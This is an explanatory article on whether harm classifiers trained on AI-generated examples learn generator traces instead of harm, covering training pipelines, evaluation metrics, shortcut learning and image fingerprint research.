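# Do harm classifiers trained on synthetic examples learn the generator instead of the harm?

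## What is a harm classifier, and why train one on generated examples?

A harm classifier is a model that labels an image, a text or a conversation as harmful or harmless under a stated policy, such as a ban on graphic violence or on instructions for making weapons. Most harm classifiers compute a score, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which the system blocks the item or sends it to a person for review. Some also identify which rule an item breaks. Developers often train these classifiers on examples generated by other AI models. A classifier trained this way may learn to recognise features typical of the model that generated its examples, and then miss the same harm in a photograph or in a person's own writing.

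*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight image classifiers, describes three uses for harm classifiers. Online platforms run them on what users upload, alongside human moderators. Image generators use them to filter output. The filter built into Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, blocks any finished picture that is too close to one of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". People who assemble training data use them to clean it. LAION, which publishes some of the largest public collections of web images, ran two harm classifiers on its collections to report the unsafe pictures in them. Harm classifiers also guard chatbots, where they check the user's request before it reaches the chatbot or the answer before it reaches the user.

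### Three common designs

The image classifier design that needs the least training uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the image shows. The developer leaves CLIP unchanged ("frozen") and trains only a small head that maps the features to a label. MultiHeaded, one of the classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, has five such heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and its developers trained them on only 800 pictures, all generated. Q16, a variant, has two learned text embeddings, one for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative", and gives each image the label of the nearer one.

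Alternatively, a developer can train a whole network for the task. NudeNet, a nudity detector, was trained this way on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled real images. The choice of design matters to the worry about generators because a small head can use only the information already in CLIP's features, whereas a network trained in full can learn to detect whatever separates the two classes, including faint patterns in the pixels.

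The third design is a general language model, or a vision-language model that reads both pictures and text, fine-tuned to give verdicts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a text classifier of this kind in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The model reads a user's request and generates one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a category of harm. The software then reduces the label to "safe" or "unsafe". Large general models can also classify without fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, but judged it impractical for cleaning large datasets because a thousand images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes.

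### Why developers generate the examples

Harmful material is rare in most places where a developer could collect it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. At these rates, a random sample of ten thousand items would contain a few dozen harmful ones at best. Harmful material is somewhat more common on the open web. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads image generators to produce unsafe pictures, ran four automatic judges over 1.5 million real web photographs; three flagged about 1% and the fourth 3.4%. Chatbot logs also contain few harmful examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely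 rare". *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that as chatbots become safer, they supply fewer bad answers for training the next classifier.

Generating examples does little to get around the legal limits on some material. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out who may do what with child sexual abuse material, mainly under US law. AI developers generally may not view it or train on it, apart from narrow exceptions, and may not generate it. Reporting hotlines may hold it and train on it but not generate it; only law enforcement may do all three. British law is moving in a similar direction. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making or possessing an image generator adapted to produce such images, including "pseudo-photographs", though that section did not take effect when the Act passed.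 In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government announced powers to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers of models, but testing a model is narrower than building a training set. The legal argument for generated data therefore applies to material that is awkward to keep or share, but not to child sexual abuse material, where real examples are hardest to get.

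Labeling harmful content may also harm the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company. About a quarter (24.4%) had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 54 of the 160 scored at a level that psychologists associate with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. We would expect this pattern if the content caused the distress, though a survey like this cannot prove that it did. Generating the examples reduces this exposure but does not end it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes red-teamers, who provoke AI models into harmful output and must then read and document it.

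Generating examples also lets the developer decide what counts as harmful. A collected dataset reflects the policy of whoever labelled it, and it may contain few of the most important cases, which are harmless examples that look harmful. A developer who generates data can request these cases directly. *BARRED* (2026) presents a method that needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples. Models with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the resulting data, matched or beat much larger models on four custom policies.

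The most common reason to train on generated examples is cost. *Fence* (2026), a paper on guardrails built from small language models, says human annotation is too slow and expensive at the scale training needs. However, it also says developers struggle to make generated text resemble real use in meaning and distribution.

### How a developer makes the training set

Details vary between teams, but most pipelines follow much the same order. Suppose a developer wants a filter for chatbot requests, and one of its rules forbids help with arson.

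The developer starts with a written policy that states what the filter should block and what it should let through. The policy behind *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 documents, 29 on harms and 17 on ordinary harmless use. This approach follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on text that language models generated from a set of natural-language rules.

The next step is a taxonomy, which breaks the policy into narrow topics so that the generator does not keep producing the same few obvious cases. HaloGuard's taxonomy has 2,940 subcategories. The entry for arson lists words that both criminals and investigators use, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate activities that a filter is most likely to confuse with arson, such as forensic fire analysis.

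The developer uses the taxonomy to write prompts for the generator. Each prompt specifies a topic, a form, such as a direct question or a role-play, and a level of detail, such as a general overview or step-by-step instructions. Some teams leave more of this to a model. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RobloxGuard, whose developers gave a language model their whole policy document and had it write a wide range of hostile requests.

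The generator, a language model for text filters or an image generator for image classifiers, then produces the examples. Many teams ask for pairs. HaloGuard's generator writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart in a single call. The two share a topic, tone and vocabulary but differ in purpose, so a classifier cannot determine the label from the word "accelerant" alone. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also generated pairs, dividing the work among 74 open models.

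A generated example does not always match the request, so another model labels each one according to the policy. These automatic labels are sometimes wrong. In RobloxGuard's comparison with human experts' labels, GPT-4o caught about 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones.

Last, the developer filters the examples. Software removes empty or garbled items and refusals. Refusals are a particular problem because a generator that declines to write something harmful still returns text. HaloGuard's filter compares candidate translations with 16 stock refusal phrases and drops any that are too close in meaning. The developer then splits the remaining examples into training and test sets, and should keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, in the same set. Otherwise the classifier can score well on the test by remembering a topic from training.

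Few such datasets are purely synthetic. HaloGuard's generator imitates the style of real user requests, and Google's image classifier *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) was trained partly on 120,000 real images.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that a classifier scores ten items. The four harmful ones receive 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the six harmless ones receive 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The decision threshold is the score above which the system flags an item. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three depend on the threshold:

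| Threshold | Items flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. The harmful item scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

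If the classifier gave the same ten scenes exactly half their original scores when they were shown as photographs, their order would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.875. But at a threshold of 0.50 the system would flag nothing, and recall would be zero. A fall in F1 on real examples may therefore mean only that the threshold needs moving, whereas a fall in AUROC means that the classifier has become worse at distinguishing harmful examples from harmless ones.

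Precision and F1 also depend on how common harm is. If there were 600 harmless items instead of six, with the same spread of scores, the threshold of 0.50 would flag 100 of them along with the three harmful ones. Precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.03, while recall and AUROC would not change. About 40% of the images in UnsafeBench are harmful, hundreds of times the prevalence that Meta reports for nudity or gore, so precision or F1 on such a benchmark does not predict performance on a platform.

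### What it would mean to learn the generator

Suppose a developer trains a harm classifier partly or wholly on examples that a generator made, and the classifier does well on new examples from the same generator. It may be responding to the harm that the policy describes, or to a generator trace, which is a regularity that the generator leaves in its output whatever the subject, such as a faint repeating pattern in the pixels or a skew in word choice. A classifier that relies on traces has learned the generator in the strict sense. It should do worse on photographs, human writing and the output of a held-out generator (one that contributed nothing to the training set), even where the harm is identical.

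A drop in performance on real examples does not show that a classifier has learned the generator instead of the harm, because at least three other things can cause such a drop.

Generated and real examples may differ in style, which a viewer or reader can notice. Qu and colleagues found that generated images often show harm in a painterly style or as a grid of small pictures, both of which are rare in photographs. In text, *HaloGuard 1.0* criticizes generated prompts that are grammatically uniform and overly explicit, and warns that a classifier trained on them "learns artifacts of generation". The faults it lists are matters of style, although the warning is worded like the strict claim. Deshpande and colleagues tracked the length of generated answers because a classifier could learn to rely on it. The boundary between style and traces is blurry because a generator may have a characteristic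 style. A rough test is whether a different prompt would remove the feature. Asking for a plain snapshot can remove the painterly look, but a trace remains whatever the prompt.

Coverage gaps are gaps in the content of the training examples. Generated examples may leave out kinds of harm that occur in the world, and the classifier then fails on those harms because it never saw them. The same would happen if a person had written the same narrow set. Kale and colleagues raise this problem for child safety, where the prompts that testers invent may not resemble what offenders type. Missing harmless examples also cause errors. An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of the harmful requests but not of the harmless ones. The resulting classifier treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The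 script was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use, and it had nothing to do with traces of the generator.

Finally, the labels may be wrong. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a language model asked simply for "unsafe" examples returns what it was trained to treat as unsafe, regardless of the developer's policy, and that many of the results are benign. A classifier that learns from benign text labelled as harmful will block too much. HaloGuard's developers found the opposite error when a model refused, in Swahili, to translate a request and the pipeline stored the refusal as a harmless example. Real data has this problem too. The three researchers who labelled UnsafeBench by hand had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of a classifier's apparent errors on real images will be disagreements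 about the policy.

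## When does it pay a classifier to recognise the generator?

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels on the training examples. It does not distinguish evidence about harm from evidence about where an example came from, so the classifier will learn to use traces of the generator whenever they help predict the label. Whether they help depends mostly on how the developer assembled the harmful and harmless examples.

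### Shortcuts

A classifier that relies on a generator trace has taken a shortcut, as an early version of HaloGuard did with non-Latin script. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location instead of shape, so it easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes appeared in other positions. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because its pictures have the same arrangement and both rules give the same answers.

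One of their real cases resembles the worry about generators. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the hospital alone predicted it reasonably well.

The standard laboratory case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A standard image network scored 97.3% on test pictures weighted to match the training mix. It scored 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

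### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains an image filter on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe images. Unsafe photographs are hard to collect, so 950 of the unsafe images are generated and 50 are real. Safe photographs are plentiful, so 950 of the safe images are real and 50 are generated. Suppose also that the classifier can always tell whether an image is real or generated. This is a simplification, but *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) cites evidence that image generators leave fingerprints that a network could use. Finally, suppose that what an image shows points to the right label 90% of the time, whether the image is real or generated, safe or unsafe.

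Each piece of evidence has a weight, the natural logarithm of how many times more often it occurs with one label than with the other. Generated images make up 95% of the unsafe images and 5% of the safe ones, a ratio of 19, so source has a weight of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Content looks unsafe in 90% of the unsafe images and 10% of the safe ones, a ratio of 9, so content has a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Because the two kinds of evidence are independent given the label and the classes are equal in size, the best possible classifier adds the weights, counting evidence for the unsafe label as positive and evidence for the safe label as negative, and flags an image if the total is above zero.

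| Source | Content looks | Unsafe images | Safe images | Total weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | unsafe | 855 | 5 | +5.14 | unsafe |
| Generated | safe | 95 | 45 | +0.75 | unsafe |
| Real | unsafe | 45 | 95 | −0.75 | safe |
| Real | safe | 5 | 855 | −5.14 | safe |

In the two middle rows, source and content conflict, and the classifier follows source both times. That is correct on this data, because 95 of the 140 photographs that look unsafe are safe, so passing them all makes fewer errors than flagging them all. The classifier gets 1,900 of the 2,000 images right, or 95%, whereas judging by content alone would get 90%. But it passes all 50 unsafe photographs and flags all 50 safe generated images. On a platform where people upload only photographs, its recall would be zero.

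Suppose the developer instead uses 500 generated and 500 real images in each class. A generated image is then equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the ratio is 1 and the weight of source is ln 1 = 0. The best classifier uses content alone and is right 90% of the time on every combination of source and label. The test score drops from 95% to 90%, but recall on unsafe photographs rises from zero to 90%. A developer who compared the two filters by their scores on their own test sets would choose the first, which misses every unsafe photograph.

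The share of generated images needs to be the same in each class, but it doesn't have to be half. A developer with only 50 unsafe photographs could put 50 photographs and 950 generated images in each class, and the classifier would again give no weight to whether an image was generated.

### Graded evidence makes the failure partial

In the example, content either looks unsafe or does not, but real evidence comes in degrees. An open wound is stronger evidence of gore than a red stain on a floor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) models graded evidence as a number z drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other. The sign of z matches the label 90% of the time when μ is about 1.28.

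A content reading of z then has a weight of 2μz, or about 2.56z, so the content of a blatant image can outweigh its source. Since source has a weight of 2.94, the best classifier flags a photograph only if z is above 2.94/2.56, or about 1.15. About 55% of unsafe photographs exceed that threshold. The table compares the two versions of the example at different source–label correlations, measured as the share of training images whose source matches their label (generated and unsafe, or real and safe).

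| Source matches label | Weight of source | Recall on unsafe photographs, all-or-nothing evidence | Recall on unsafe photographs, graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 77% |
| 90% | 2.20 | tie | 66% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0% | 55% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0% | 30% |

When the evidence is all-or-nothing, an image's source does no damage until it predicts the label more reliably than the content does, and then recall collapses. When the evidence is graded, the damage begins as soon as source predicts the label at all, and it grows steadily. False alarms also rise, and when source predicts the label 95% of the time, the classifier flags 45% of safe generated images. Such a filter still catches blatantly harmful photographs but misses borderline ones, so a developer who tries it on a few obvious cases may not notice the fault.

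### Trained networks may lean on source even more

These figures describe the best possible classifier. A trained network can do worse, because training tends to favour whichever feature is simplest to use.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows how strong this tendency can be. The researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs did not change their outputs, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to separate the cars from the trucks. In a second, numerical dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature,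 and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. A classifier could therefore rely on a simple enough generator trace even when the harm itself predicts the label better.

Hermann and colleagues measured this tendency against the best possible classifier. Their content-like feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they made a second, less reliable feature easier to extract by scaling it up. With large enough scaling, networks relied mainly on the second feature, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively free of the bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Harm classifiers that train only a linear head on frozen CLIP features may therefore be less prone to this bias, but the experiments did not test that design.

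It is unclear whether a generator trace counts as easy to extract. In another of their experiments, an image network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when its colour was the less reliable clue. A trace that covers the whole picture would have the same advantage of size, but it might still be hard to extract if it is faint. A style difference, such as a painterly look, also covers the whole picture and is strong, so it is the more likely shortcut.

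*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how a shortcut takes over in a simple two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, but a third input matches the label in nearly every example. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It then fits almost all the examples with a wide margin, so little error remains to drive further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule too, though it keeps the shortcut.

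*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a formula for when a shortcut dominates in a toy linear model whose true feature is always right. If the shortcut matches the label in a share α of the examples, it dominates when its strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the true feature. At 95%, the multiplier is 0.9, so a shortcut 12% stronger than the true feature dominates. At 75%, the shortcut must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% it cannot dominate at any strength.

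The amount of data also matters, and more is not always better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. Describing a rule takes a fixed number of bits, and each example whose label the rule leaves uncertain takes more. A complicated rule is worth its longer description only if there are enough examples for it to save more bits on labels than the description adds.

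In the worked example, knowing the source as well as the content saves about 0.3 bits per image, or roughly 600 bits over 2,000 images. An ideal learner that already used the content would also use the generator's trace if describing how to detect it took fewer than 600 bits. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the limit rises to about 30,000 bits, and much subtler traces become worth learning. When the shortcut is simple and the content is complicated, more data helps, because the extra examples save enough bits to justify the longer description that the content needs. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and their networks moved from one feature to another in the predicted order.

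### Four ways to build the training set

The source–label correlation is a product of the developer's choices, although developers may not think of it as one. Four designs cover most cases.

The easiest training set to build combines generated unsafe examples with real safe ones, because safe photographs and ordinary human writing are easy to find. Every generated example is then unsafe and every real one is safe, so a classifier can label the whole set correctly just by recognising the generator. Adding more examples of the same kind does not change this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes the same problem in collections of chatbot prompts: if a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely benign, any feature that identifies the dataset also gives the label.

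Both classes can come from one generator, as in HaloGuard's paired requests. A trace that appears on every example does not help predict the label, so its weight is zero. This holds only if the developer uses the generator in the same way for both classes. If the unsafe examples come from a version with its safety training removed, or from a different prompt template, the two classes again have different sources. The design also provides no real examples. A content feature that is 90% reliable in generated images may be less reliable in photographs, and the classifier would then do worse on photographs even though it used no trace.

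**Several generators with different refusal rates.** Suppose a developer asks each of two generators for 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts. Generator A always complies, while generator B refuses 80% of the unsafe requests. Once the developer has removed the refusals, 1,000 of the 1,200 unsafe texts come from A, but only half of the 2,000 safe ones do. A's trace now has a weight of 0.51 towards "unsafe" and B's a weight of 1.10 towards "safe". Neither can outweigh clear content, which has a weight of 2.20, but both shift borderline cases. Refusal rates can differ by more than this. In *PersonaHate*, a set of generated hate speech, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) got usable text from 12% to 99% of their prompts, depending on the generator. The developer can prevent these shifts by balancing each generator's safe and unsafe texts after filtering, here by keeping only 200 of B's safe texts.

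**Generated and real examples in both classes.** If the generated share is the same in each class, an example's source (real or generated) doesn't predict the label on its own, but it still can in combination with another feature. Qraitem and colleagues studied the practice of correcting a lopsided set of real images by adding generated ones. For example, if most of the real landbirds are on land, the developer generates landbirds on water. Bird and background are now balanced, but a generated picture with water in it probably shows a landbird, and a real one probably shows a waterbird. Qraitem and colleagues proved that adding generated images to a real set lopsided in this way cannot make the label independent of background and source taken together.

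A harm filter could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the unsafe class has 500 real photographs of nudity and 500 generated scenes of violence, and the safe class has 500 generated pictures of swimwear and 500 real photographs of boxing. Each class is half generated, but among the pictures of fighting, every generated one is unsafe and every real one is safe, so the classifier could separate them by recognising the generator. The developer has to make the proportion of generated images the same in both classes within each topic as well as overall.

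An imperfect mixture of real and generated pictures can still be much better than real pictures alone. Qraitem and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 30.6% on real pictures of dogs and birds when trained only on the lopsided real set. Adding generated pictures raised this to 48.9% or 59.5%, depending on the method. It rose to 72.6% when the network trained on balanced generated pictures first and on real ones afterwards, so that the two sources never appeared together.

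Balance removes the shortcut because it makes source useless for predicting the label, but it cannot fix a coverage gap because it adds no new kinds of harm to the training set. The balanced filter from the worked example catches 90% of unsafe photographs. Suppose that 30% of the unsafe photographs on a platform show a kind of harm missing from the training set, and that the filter flags these only as often as it flags safe images, 10% of the time. Its recall falls to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. A biased source can lower recall by the same amount, as the 90% row of the second table shows. The two faults can be distinguished by their false alarms, because the shortcut also makes the filter flag too many safe generated images and a coverage gap does not.

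Experiments on shortcuts confirm that balance has this limit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods designed to resist shortcuts lost accuracy on their worst group when the make-up of the rare groups changed, for instance when they contained different species of bird. Balance does not guarantee equal accuracy either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that a network can do worse on groups that are more complex for it, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut. If photographs are more complex for a filter than generated pictures, a filter trained on equal shares of both may still be less accurate on photographs.

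### Instead of the harm, or as well as it?

A classifier that misses unsafe photographs may have learned to recognise only the generator, or it may have learned to recognise both the generator and harm but given too much weight to the image's source. At a fixed threshold, these two classifiers can make exactly the same errors, but the second is far easier to repair.

The best classifier in the worked example has learned both the source of an image and whether it looks unsafe. It gives a total of −0.75 to photographs that look unsafe and −5.14 to those that look safe. Both totals are below zero, so it flags no photographs, but it ranks the unsafe-looking ones higher, and its AUROC on photographs is 0.90. A classifier that used source alone would give every photograph −2.94 and have an AUROC of 0.5. If the platform carried only photographs, the operator could move the first classifier's threshold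 to −2 and get 90% of them right, but no threshold would let the source-only classifier separate unsafe photographs from safe ones.

Moving the threshold is not enough when a platform carries both generated and real images. Suppose half the images are generated and source is no longer related to harm. The first classifier then has an AUROC of 0.70, and its best single threshold gives 70% accuracy, compared with 90% for a classifier that ignores source. To close that gap, the developer has to remove the classifier's weight on source.

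There is good evidence that real networks often learn both content and source. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. With the usual 95% correlation between bird and background in training, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary pictures and 93.7% on grey. With a perfect correlation, it was 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the others had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the background outweighed the bird in some of their predictions. They also found that a network's score for a picture is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, just as the worked example adds scores for content and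 source.

They therefore kept everything the network had learned except its last layer, which weighs the features and produces the classification, and trained a new last layer on a small set in which bird and background were balanced. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method also improved a classifier that flags toxic comments, where the shortcut was the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracy rose less there, from 55.6% to 70.1%, and many errors remained. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

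The repair depends on the network having learned the content well enough, and Kirichenko and colleagues found one case where it had not. They used pictures like Shah and colleagues', with a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, a new last layer could not recover the photograph well from the network's features. When it matched in 99% of them, a new last layer did almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. The first design, with all the unsafe examples generated and all the safe ones real, is therefore the most likely to produce a classifier that has learned the generator instead of the harm. A developer who cannot balance the sources should still include some unsafe photographs and some safe generated images.

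## What traces do generators leave, and can a harm classifier read them?

The worked example assumed that a classifier can always tell generated examples from real ones. This is nearly true in the laboratory, where networks trained to detect generated pictures usually distinguish them from photographs with over 95% accuracy, and others trained to identify which of five chatbots wrote an answer are right 97% of the time. A harm classifier works in worse conditions, because it isn't trained to identify sources, it shrinks the images it receives, and platforms have already compressed many of them. Even so, much of the evidence of an example's source remains.

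### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it into a picture. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate a compressed "latent" grid, which a decoder network then enlarges, typically by a factor of 4 or 8 in each direction. GANs (generative adversarial networks), the leading type before diffusion models, enlarge the picture in several steps.

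Enlarging the grid creates new positions that need values. The simplest method copies each value, so a row of 3, 7, 4 becomes 3, 3, 7, 7, 4, 4. The row can now change only between pairs, so it has a pattern that repeats every two pixels whatever the picture shows. Later layers smooth the row but rarely remove the pattern completely.

A Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, makes this faint repetition easy to find. A pattern that repeats every P pixels produces peaks at multiples of 1/P cycles per pixel. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, compared three similar latent diffusion models. Two enlarged by a factor of 4 and had peaks at multiples of 1/4, while the third enlarged by a factor of 8 and had peaks at multiples of 1/8.

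In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tested the cause by training three versions of StyleGAN, a GAN, on photographs of bedrooms and changing only how the network filled in new pixels when enlarging an image. A linear classifier that used the images' frequencies distinguished generated images from real ones with 98.2% accuracy when the GAN copied pixels, 86.0% with light smoothing and 84.2% with heavier smoothing. Smoothing weakened the trace, but a small nonlinear network still distinguished all three versions' images from photographs perfectly.

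The decoder can leave the pattern even when no image has been generated. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which added the peaks but barely changed the content. Corvi and colleagues also found regular patterns in images from two early autoregressive generators, which predict an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, and then decode it. A multimodal model that produces images this way would probably leave similar traces if it ends with a similar decoder.

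Images from more recent generators still have the peaks. Mandelli and colleagues found them in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, and built a detector that measures only the energy on a regular grid of frequencies. With its threshold set to flag 5% of real images, it detected every image from Flux 1.1 Pro and Midjourney and 98.5% from DALL·E 3, but only 53.6% from SDXL, another version of Stable Diffusion.

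However, removing the peaks does not hide the source. When Mandelli and colleagues erased them, one of five learned detectors lost about half its detections and another lost 11% to 26%, depending on the grid erased. The other three lost less than 10% on average, so they must mostly use other evidence.

### From camera fingerprints to model fingerprints

The search for these traces began with a method for identifying cameras, which relies on small flaws in a camera's sensor that leave the same faint mark on every photograph it takes. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar mark in GAN images. They used a filter to estimate each image's visible content, then subtracted that estimate to get a residual. If each residual is a fixed fingerprint plus random noise, averaging N residuals keeps the fingerprint and shrinks the noise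 by a factor of √N, or about 23 for the 512 images they used. Comparing new residuals with the fingerprints of two GANs distinguished the GANs' images with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.998.

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a network to find the fingerprints itself. One test used ten copies of the same GAN, trained on the same faces, that differed only in their random starting values. The network identified which copy had produced an image, or whether it was a photograph, with 99.1% accuracy, compared with about 9% for guessing.

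A GAN with its safety training removed could therefore leave traces that differ from the standard version's. A later experiment suggests that diffusion models in the same family may leave more similar traces than GANs do.

### Marks that come from the file

Generators usually produce images in a few fixed sizes, whereas photographs come in many. This difference helped Marra and colleagues in a 2018 contest to sort 1,000 images into real and GAN-generated. The images ranged from 52 × 256 to 4608 × 3072 pixels, but a large cluster, all from one GAN, measured exactly 1024 × 1024. Identifying that cluster contributed to their AUROC of 0.999.

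File formats can also reveal the source. In the collection Mandelli and colleagues used, images from eight generators are uncompressed and those from two, Adobe Firefly and Freepik, are JPEGs. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves its own grid. If a developer combines uncompressed generated images with JPEG photographs, a classifier can use the grid to tell them apart. Saving everything as JPEG afterwards may not fully solve the problem, because the photographs will have been compressed twice and the generated images once.

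Generators can learn to reproduce compression marks. Corvi and colleagues found a JPEG-like grid in the output of two diffusion models and traced it to the models' training photographs, which had all been compressed at the same quality.

### Differences that people miss

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well ordinary image networks separate real from generated pictures. Most tests used 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and 100,000 images from a generator trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and tested it on 50,000 new images of each kind. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on images from generators including StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and SiT-XL, which uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion.

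| Generator | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-ViT-H/2 (diffusion) | 99.95% | 98.06% | 99.89% |
| EDM2-XXL (diffusion, 512 × 512 pixels) | 99.73% | 95.15% | 86.44% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 99.69% | 99.95% | 96.85% |
| SiT-XL | 99.87% | not tested | not tested |

When both sets came from the same generator, accuracy was between 50% and 51%, so the method does not find differences where there are none. An accuracy of 99.95% on two equally common kinds of image implies that their distributions overlap by no more than about 0.1%.

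The supplement to *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* compares classifiers with nineteen graduate students who had experience in machine learning and could zoom in on large high-resolution screens. The classifiers clearly outperformed the students at telling photographs from generated images. The students were close to guessing when they had to distinguish the output of two diffusion models, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, which a ResNet-50 separated with 99.66% accuracy.

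The classifiers may succeed partly by detecting traces in the real photographs. Corvi and colleagues found faint JPEG traces in ImageNet photographs but none in the images generated by two diffusion models trained on those photographs. A harm classifier could use traces in real images just as easily as traces in generated ones.

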